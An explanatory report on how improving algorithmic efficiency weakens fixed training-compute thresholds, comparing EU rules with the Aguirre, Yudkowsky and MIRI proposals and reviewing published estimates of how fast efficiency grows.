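# Keeping training-compute thresholds meaningful as algorithmic efficiency improves

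## What is a training-compute threshold, and why do better algorithms weaken it?

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations above which training an AI model triggers a rule. Developers who exceed it may have to notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous abilities, and the strictest proposals would ban training above the threshold. The United States introduced such a threshold by executive order in 2023 and has since revoked it. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024.

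Lawmakers set the threshold at a fixed number of operations, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer. As a result, developers can train more capable models below the threshold each year. How much more capable depends mainly on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs these operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Institute for Law & AI) likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second,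 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, it would take a thousand A100s a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a hundred thousand A100s a year to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Estimating a model's training compute takes two facts about it. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Hence the usual estimate:

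**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The shortcut works well. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a much more detailed calculation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are used for any one token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the compute was about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate this by a factor of more than thirty.

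That result is 3% below the EU's threshold, so whether V4-Pro crosses it could depend on what the regulator counts. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. It counts post-training and the compute a developer spends generating private synthetic data. Including post-training would probably put V4-Pro over the threshold. But the Commission excludes compute spent on the parent models in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models and distilling them into one, so it is unclear whether the compute spent on the specialists would count.

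The Commission also lets developers exclude the compute used for exploratory research that leads to better training techniques. A company could use 10^25 FLOP on experiments to find a more efficient training method, and only the compute for the final run using that method would count towards the threshold.

### Why regulators count compute, and what they do with the number

Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute in regulation, call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and its training data, and so can notify a regulator in advance. Capabilities can't be tested until the model exists.

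A compute threshold also exempts most academics and small companies, because few of them can spend enough on training to reach it. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. The threshold is also hard to evade, because with a given algorithm, training with less compute produces a weaker model. Better algorithms undo this last advantage by letting developers train an equally capable model with less compute.

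A training-compute threshold can be a trigger or a cap, and the effects of setting it wrongly differ. Training above a trigger is legal but brings extra duties. Under the EU's trigger, the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate serious risks and report serious incidents. Mistakes can be corrected, because a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Training above a cap is illegal. A cap that is too high allows dangerous models, while one that is too low prevents harmless, useful models from being built, so nobody finds out that they were harmless.

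*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, draws the same distinction under the names "strict" and "regulated". Four of the eight proposals give figures. All four include a cap, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, including the one in Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human". Three of the four also include a trigger a hundred times lower than the cap.

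### What efficiency does to a fixed number

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. One example of a gain is a smaller model that DeepSeek made later in 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its base version (the model before post-training) is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. It uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate takes roughly 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total. A cap at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden V4-Pro and allowed the newer model. Some of the improvement came from better training data, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

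Researchers express such gains as effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If reaching the same performance takes a third of the operations it took a year ago, a run of 10^25 FLOP today is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP last year. The gain depends on how performance is measured, since a method may save a lot of compute when judged by prediction error but much less when judged by a coding test. This is partly why Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to write effective compute into rules. Effective compute is still a convenient unit for working out what a fixed limit permits.

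Let *g* be the efficiency multiplier, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. With a cap of *C* FLOP, after *t* years:

**effective compute that the fixed cap permits = C × g^t**

**cap that would hold capability constant = C / g^t**

A cap of 10^27 FLOP that nobody adjusts for three years then fares as follows.

| Efficiency multiplier (per year) | Compute that would have bought the same capability at the start | Cap needed after three years to hold capability constant |
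|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6x | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10x | 10^30 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |

The rates in the table are illustrations; *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. At 3x, a government that wanted its cap to keep its original meaning would have to lower it to nearly four times the compute of V4-Pro's pretraining. At 6x, the cap would have to fall to near the compute of V4.1-Flash's, and at 10x the government would have to forbid runs a quarter the size of V4.1-Flash's.

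Errors in *g* compound in the same way. If a regulator lowers the cap assuming that *g* is 3x per year when it is actually 6x, the cap will be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three.

The formulas also show how long a reporting trigger set below a cap remains effective. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP, the trigger is 10^25 FLOP, and a capability initially requires 10^27 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute required falls below the trigger after 4.2 years. At 6x a year this takes 2.6 years, and at 10x it takes two. From then on, a developer can reach that capability without reporting anything.

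The calculations above use the same *g* for every year, developer and size of run, which is a simplification. The second formula also holds capability constant, but the risk from a given capability may change. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as setting only an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall, because society may learn to defend itself against a capability or find it less dangerous than feared. This argument seems stronger for triggers than for caps, because a regulator can watch the models above a trigger and relax the duties if they prove harmless, while supporters of a cap don't want such models built to find out.

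### Cheaper chips are a different matter

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as computing power gets cheaper and as better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, but only the second trend weakens a compute threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200-fold. Over roughly that period, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled every two years, which accounts for a factor of 4. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the number of operations needed every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. Together, the two trends explain a 160-fold fall, close to the total, with most of it due to better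 algorithms.

The factor of 4 changes who can afford a run but not how many operations the run needs, so cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^27 FLOP more capable. Arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers lets a chip do more operations per second, but it doesn't lower the count either, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding on this point in the AI Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for amending the threshold. They argue that cheaper hardware can be a reason to revisit a threshold, but only because it brings more companies, including smaller ones, within the rule's reach.

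### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in one expression. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f_h*(*i*) operations, a number that depends on the hardware, and those operations produce a level of performance, *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), that depends on the algorithms. Both functions rise over time, so a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and the same spending yields higher performance (the performance effect). They adapted both effects from Tucker and colleagues (2020), *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, where the scarce input was data.

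To illustrate the effects, Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a capability X that none of them can yet reach. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches X first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer is well past X. If X is dangerous, governments can use the time between the large developer discovering it and everyone else reaching it, which Heim and Pilz call a "critical period", to prepare defences.

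The model rests on assumptions that the paper later relaxes. Leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithms secret, both of which widen their lead. Publishing an AI model's parameters narrows the lead, because it gives the capability to people who could not have paid for the training. The lead also narrows when performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Once further gains stop mattering, as happened long ago with reading handwritten digits, the leaders can no longer pull ahead and the rest catch up.

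A cap on training compute changes only the largest budget that anyone may use. The richest developers can no longer buy a lead with bigger runs, but both effects continue. Developers at the cap gain from each new algorithm at the rate *C* × *g^t*, so they still reach new capabilities, though later than they would have with unlimited budgets. Developers far below the cap need less compute each year to match what once required a run at the cap. Cheaper chips also let more companies afford a run at the cap, so the leaders' advantage could shrink to the algorithms they have kept secret, which would shorten the critical period.

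A trigger does not limit how much compute developers use, so the leaders' newest models stay above it as long as they keep enlarging their training runs, even while other developers reproduce older capabilities below it. Erben and colleagues accept that trade-off for the EU. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would not keep lowering it to cover a fixed level of capability. A cap is meant to forbid a level of capability, so it fails if developers can reach that level with less compute than the cap allows.

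## What do plans to cap training say about lowering the cap?

People who propose caps on training compute know that better algorithms will make the caps less effective, and several of their plans provide for lowering the cap later. The plans differ in how much they specify in advance about who would lower it, on what evidence, and how quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argued in a 2023 essay for TIME magazine that governments should shut down the large computer clusters that train AI. He also wanted them to put a ceiling on training compute and then "move it downward over the coming years" to offset more efficient training. He gives no starting number for the ceiling and no method for deciding how far to lower it. He considers one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet,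 but would drop it if it complicated the ban.

### The limits in "Keep the Future Human"

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes banning training above 10^27 FLOP and requiring developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The essay aims to prevent both artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as top human experts, and superintelligence, which goes beyond that.

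A second cap limits inference, the running of a trained model, to 10^20 FLOP/s, which restricts how fast an AI system can work through a problem. Aguirre estimates that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question in a puzzle test that people answer in 10 to 100 seconds. To match human speed, o3 would therefore have needed roughly 10^20 FLOP/s. A more efficient model would need fewer operations for the same puzzle, so this cap also becomes less restrictive as models improve.

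Aguirre says little about why the training cap should be 10^27. In a note, Aguirre writes that no model had yet used that much compute (GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25) and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower number. The cap isn't tied to any particular capability, which makes it harder to adjust, because a regulator can't hold a capability constant without knowing which one the cap is supposed to exclude.

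Aguirre treats the cap as a backstop against superintelligence and concedes that a compute limit probably won't stop disruptive AGI unless it is quite low. For AGI, he relies more on regulation and on strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm done by highly capable, general and autonomous systems even if nobody could prove negligence.

But the liability rule also contains a compute threshold. Under the essay's *Appendixes*, a developer can escape strict liability by showing that its model stayed below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, or at most 10^26 FLOP for training. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP at the start takes 10^26 after 2.1 years. From then on, a developer could build a model with that capability under ordinary liability rules, unless someone had lowered this threshold as well.

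### What counts towards the cap

Aguirre counts much more than the final training run. For any output of an AI system, the essay defines a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. This includes producing the output, training the model and preparing its data. If another model generated some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. A computation is left out only if there is a clear reason to believe that it made no difference.

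Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^26. Under Aguirre's rules, the smaller model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the cap. The European Commission's guidelines would leave out the 8 × 10^26 spent on the larger model. When someone fine-tunes an existing model by training it further, Aguirre's rules likewise add the new compute to that model's total. Counting this earlier training slows the erosion of the cap somewhat. Distillation can look like a large gain in efficiency, but much of that gain disappears once the larger model's training is counted.

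If a developer trains several models and discards some "on the basis of human judgment", Aguirre makes an exception and doesn't count the discarded trials towards the model it keeps. Aguirre gives no reason, and the exception seems at odds with the definition, because a better result in one of those trials could have led the developer to keep a different model. The exception is probably there because the graph stops at human decisions, and a person's choice separates the discarded trials from the final model. On that reading, all the trials would count if software ran them and picked the winner.

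The exception matters because researchers find better algorithms largely by trying many and dropping the ones that fail. Like the Commission's exemption for exploratory research, the exception leaves those experiments out of the count if each stays below the cap.

AI systems that do research might be treated differently. Read literally, the definition includes in the causal graph a model that wrote its successor's training code, since different code would have produced a different successor. The old model's compute would then count toward the new model's total, unless a person had significantly changed the code. If each generation of models designed the next, the totals would grow until they reached the cap, even if no single training run came close. Aguirre doesn't discuss this case, and a regulator would have to decide whether to apply the definition that literally.

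### From an American pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example of how to introduce the caps, the United States first acts alone. Citing national security, the government would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same, and could lift the pause if they refused.

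Within about a year, the government would require developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chip makers to build controls into their chips. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In the last stage, chips would report their use directly to this agency. The agency would agree limits with its member countries, and those countries would make the limits legally binding.

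The agency gets the power to change the cap in this last stage. According to *Appendixes*, it can lower the cap if necessary "to compensate for better algorithms etc." It can also raise the cap if that is safe and advisable, and Aguirre suggests "provable safety guarantees" as the standard.

The main text adds only that both caps are "adjustable as appropriate". Neither the governance chapter nor the appendices include a measure of algorithmic efficiency, a timetable for reviewing the caps or a rule for deciding how far to lower them. It is also unclear whether a member country could block a reduction, because one sentence has the agency agree limits in discussion with the members, while another allows it to lower the limit and does not mention the members.

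In a note, Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at the same rate, Aguirre writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The compute needed for a capability that now requires training at the cap would fall to the registration threshold in five years. Aguirre expects that over the next decade the caps may have to be tightened or may lose their relevance, and that governments may need to regulate risks or capabilities directly. The caps are meant to give governments time to prepare for that.

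Setting up the agency would take some of this time. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. If the international agreement took as long and efficiency improved 3x a year, a run at the cap on the day the agency opened would match a run of 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP using the algorithms available when the pause began. National governments could lower their own caps in the meantime, but any that did would hold back its own companies while foreign competitors carried on.

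### The MIRI draft: a lower cap and a procedure for changing it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has published a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit.

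The researchers count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above that level by mid-2025. Many of those models are public and nobody can recall them, so the draft also bans further training of existing models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would have to approve new runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing.

Aguirre suggests using 16-bit operations as the standard unit, with conversion factors for other formats. If an 8-bit operation then counted as half a 16-bit one, a developer could perform twice as many of them under the cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prevent this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

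Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They set the cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to provide "a buffer against algorithmic progress". How long the buffer lasts depends on the rate of progress. If efficiency improved 3x a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 6.3 years to match what a run of 10^27 FLOP, the level where Aguirre's cap begins, could achieve at the start. At 10x a year, it would take three years. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which should make the buffer last longer if the restrictions work.

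The researchers cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical cap. That limit didn't need regular adjustment to stay meaningful, because 150 kilotons is the same amount of energy whatever the bomb's design.

A limit set in FLOP needs adjusting, so the draft includes a procedure for changing the number without amending the treaty. A technical body would propose and make changes, overseen by an Executive Council that would initially include only the United States and China. Either country could veto a change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This emergency power could be useful because progress sometimes comes in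 jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven.

The researchers present the consensus requirement as a safeguard because it would prevent either country from relaxing the thresholds on its own under short-term pressure. But it would also prevent either country from tightening them for more than thirty days without the other's consent. A government might well refuse, since a lower cap could stop training runs its own companies had planned, and the old cap would then stay in force. The draft doesn't specify whether the technical body could renew an emergency change when it expired.

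### What evidence would justify a lower cap?

The MIRI draft gives the technical body a way to find out how fast algorithms are improving. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the body would see the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and afterwards it could test the finished model. Scher and colleagues intend these tests to inform decisions about the thresholds.

Suppose the technical body finds that models trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP are now as capable as models that needed 10^24 two years earlier. Efficiency has improved fivefold, or about 2.2x a year, so the cap would have to fall to 2 × 10^23 to hold capability constant. The draft doesn't require that reduction. The technical body could leave the cap alone if even the improved models seemed harmless, or cut it further to stay ahead of the next improvement.

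It would also have some control over the rate. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which covers methods of preparing data as well as training algorithms. A company that secretly discovered a better method couldn't legally use it in a run of that size. Efficiency in declared runs would therefore improve mainly as fast as the technical body added techniques to the list. The list wouldn't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. It also wouldn't stop people who were breaking the rules, and the tests wouldn't reveal their methods.

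Another difficulty is timing. Peter Barnett of MIRI, who also worked on the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. But he also argues that once such a model exists, governments may be unable to verify that every copy has been deleted. The technical body would therefore have to lower the cap before a dangerous model appeared below it. It would have to act on a forecast, while every model it had tested was still safe, and persuade both the United States and China to accept that forecast.

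Raising the cap would need the same agreement. The technical body could also authorise individual runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether, including a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

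### Plans for the longer term

The campaign group ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* as a response to extinction risk, meant to last at least 20 years. Aguirre endorses the plan, but describes it as more centralised than "Keep the Future Human" and thinks it would take even more political will. It would put all frontier development under a single international body and rely more on outright bans than on graduated restrictions. This could make efficiency gains easier to measure, because an organisation that trained all the most advanced models would know directly how much compute its new methods saved.

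Over 20 years, though, lowering a cap can't be enough on its own. If efficiency improved 3x a year, a cap that started at 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single A100 chip can perform in 15 minutes. A plan meant to last that long has to slow the improvement of algorithms or prohibit something other than compute. A ban on a type of system doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, but inspectors would have to recognise the system, which is harder than counting operations.

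Regular reviews can also keep a cap from being forgotten. Miotti and Wasil's "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" would have member countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Scher and colleagues schedule a general review of their agreement only every three years and say this may be too slow. If efficiency improves 3x a year, it improves 27-fold between those reviews, though the technical body could change the thresholds at any time. An annual meeting guarantees that governments discuss the cap, but they could still fail to agree on a new one.

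### How much the plans leave to officials

The table compares the three plans whose provisions for moving the cap appear above in most detail.

| | Yudkowsky's essay | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cap on training | No number | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Who may change it | Not specified | National governments, later an international agency | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
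| Evidence for lowering it | More efficient training, with no measure | Better algorithms, with no measure | Tests of models trained below the cap, with no set trigger |
| Speed | "Over the coming years" | No timetable | Immediately in an emergency, but for 30 days unless the council approves |
| Can it rise? | Only a reduction is mentioned | Yes, if shown to be safe | Yes, and individual runs may exceed it |

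Yudkowsky says little more than that the cap should fall over time. Aguirre says more about what to count and assigns the decision to an agency, but leaves the agency to work out when and how to act. The MIRI draft comes closest to a working system because it specifies a procedure and a source of evidence, but officials would still have to decide what result should lead to a reduction and how large it should be.

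There is a reasonable case for leaving those decisions open, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that a schedule written into a treaty could be badly wrong. Officials who see the latest training methods and test results could do better. But they would have to argue for each reduction against companies and governments that wanted to keep training at the existing limit. If the officials fail to agree, the cap stays where it is under both Aguirre's plan and the MIRI draft.

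## How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve, and how is it measured?

Published estimates of the efficiency multiplier range from about 3x to 60x a year. The table shows how long it takes, at different rates, before a developer can use a tenth of the compute allowed by a fixed cap to match what once required all of it.

| Efficiency multiplier (per year) | Time for a fixed cap to lose a factor of ten |
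|---|---|
| 3x | 25 months |
| 6x | 15 months |
| 10x | 12 months |
| 60x | 7 months |

The range is so wide partly because the data are poor. To estimate the multiplier, researchers need to know the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most tests of capability stop being useful within a year or two because new models get nearly everything right. Estimates also differ because some researchers measure how fast the best methods improve, while others measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls.

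### Fitting a scaling law to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate, about 3x a year, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and used the 231 for which they could find the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the publication date and the prediction error on a standard collection of text, such as Wikipedia articles.

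They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

**prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset were, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the data. Increasing *N* or *D* reduces the error.

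The researchers then added time to the equation. Their version treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, using multipliers that each grow by a constant percentage every year. They chose the growth rates that best fit the published errors. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates combine into a single growth rate for effective compute. If each multiplier doubled every 18 months, for example, effective compute would double every nine months.

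The researchers tried about 90 variants of the equation, testing how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred variant, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7x efficiency gain each year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, gives almost the same range, roughly 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study.

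This estimate is best treated as historical, because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they leave out the reasoning models that followed. It is also hard to tell how much better algorithms and larger training runs each contributed, because developers adopted both at the same time. And if the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the compute needed for a given error should have fallen about 22,000-fold, but the researchers found no fall that large in their dataset.

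Anson Ho, the first author, has since become more doubtful about the estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho discusses the economist Parker Whitfill's objection that the equation assumes all developers had equally good methods at any given time. This assumption is clearly false, and Whitfill argued that it could bias the result in either direction. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho keeps 3x a year as the central figure but, using updated data, widens the confidence interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

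### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Regulators care more about what a model can do than about its prediction error. Developers usually measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. But a benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 may be too easy to distinguish between models released two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale.

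The method works because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. If an old model and a middling one were tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model were tested on a hard benchmark, the researchers can compare the old and new models indirectly. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty. The researchers then find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

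The next step relates capability to training compute:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

The constant *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute alone. To estimate it, the researchers looked at three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because each family contains models of different sizes made with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points of capability. The capability that compute doesn't explain, *b*, represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.

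These two numbers give the efficiency multiplier. For capability to stay the same while *b* rises by 0.297, the term *k* × ln(compute) has to fall by 0.297. Dividing by 0.168 shows that the natural logarithm of compute falls by 1.77, so compute itself falls by a factor of *e*^1.77:

**exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6x a year**

The weak point is *k*, because small changes in it greatly change the result and the estimate uses only twelve models, four from each family. Using one family at a time, the researchers get 5x a year from Llama, 4x from Llama 2 and 20x from Llama 3.1. They are suspicious of the 20x figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1x and 50x a year.

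They could have avoided relying on Meta's models by estimating *k* from every model with a known training compute. That gives 2.7x a year, which is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this approach attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms. They also tried estimating the effects of compute and release date together, which gave 20x, but the two are so closely linked that it is hard to separate their effects.

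Another version tracks the models with the highest *b* at each date, which are those that got the most out of their compute, whether or not they were the most capable. By this measure, efficiency improved about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

### Finding the cheapest model that matches an old score

The highest estimates come from a more direct method. Aaron Scher (2025), also first author of the MIRI draft treaty, describes it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the first model in the dataset to reach it. Scher then finds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any previous one. A line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell.

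For a score of 20, for instance, the line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and runs through eight models to July 2025, and the compute falls 8.6x a year. Scher repeated this for scores from 5 upwards in steps of 5 and combined the nine that had enough data. The median was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores Scher trusted most was 57x a year, which the title rounds to "60×".

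The average depends heavily on one score. The compute needed to score 45 appears to fall about 30,000x a year, partly because the first model to reach that score, xAI's Grok 3, used an exceptional amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth as much, and algorithms plainly didn't improve tenfold in a week. But even without Grok 3, the compute needed falls more than 3,000x a year, far faster than for the other scores. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the average from 57x to about 25x, so the median looks like a better guide.

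Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell only to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah then withdrew the objection.

Shah still thinks the method overstates progress. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also do more reasoning before they answer, which raises their scores but takes more compute each time someone uses them. But Shah agrees that 3x is too low for this kind of progress. Scher and Shah also made similar predictions about how much compute it would take, a year later, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025. Scher's prediction implied a 20-fold fall in compute and Shah's a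 13-fold fall.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by about 40x in a year. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and the newer one used so many more tokens in its answers that it cost more to run. But the comparison does show that such a fast fall in training compute isn't just a product of fitting lines to noisy data.

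Ho, Denain and colleagues had used much the same method with their own capability scale. Their median was 10x a year, with results for different levels of capability ranging from 2x to 400x. They put this in an appendix because they considered it less reliable than their main estimate. Scher finds that unconvincing, since the main estimate depends on twelve models and the appendix uses more. Neither method has enough data to be precise, but medians of 10x and 16x from different capability scales are fairly close. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2x to 200x.

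### Estimates from competitions and prices

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows exactly how much compute each run used. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach uses the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each model has to reach a set prediction error on a fixed collection of text. The main contest limits models to about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019.

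Gundlach compares the records with estimates of the compute used to train the original GPT-2. The compute needed fell about 30-fold over seven years, or 1.6x a year. The competition holds training data constant, and adding the gains from better data raises the rate to about 2.2x a year.

The competition also shows whether developers are saving operations or just using their chips better. Only saving operations weakens a limit measured in FLOP. Since the competition began in 2024, nearly all the time saved has come from using fewer operations. Improvements that didn't reduce the FLOP count made training only about 1.1 times faster.

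Gundlach's rate is probably too low for the models that caps are meant to stop. Entrants in the competition can't change the model's size, and their training runs are millions of times smaller than a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important improvements save proportionally more compute in larger runs. But some of the tricks that win the competition may not work at all in larger models.

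The price of using AI is another source of evidence. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. They then looked only at models with public parameters, to reduce the effect of companies cutting their profit margins, and subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining fall, about 3x a year, to better algorithms.

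This measures inference, so it doesn't show how quickly a cap on training compute weakens. It is more relevant to the inference cap in "Keep the Future Human", which at that rate would become ten times weaker in about two years.

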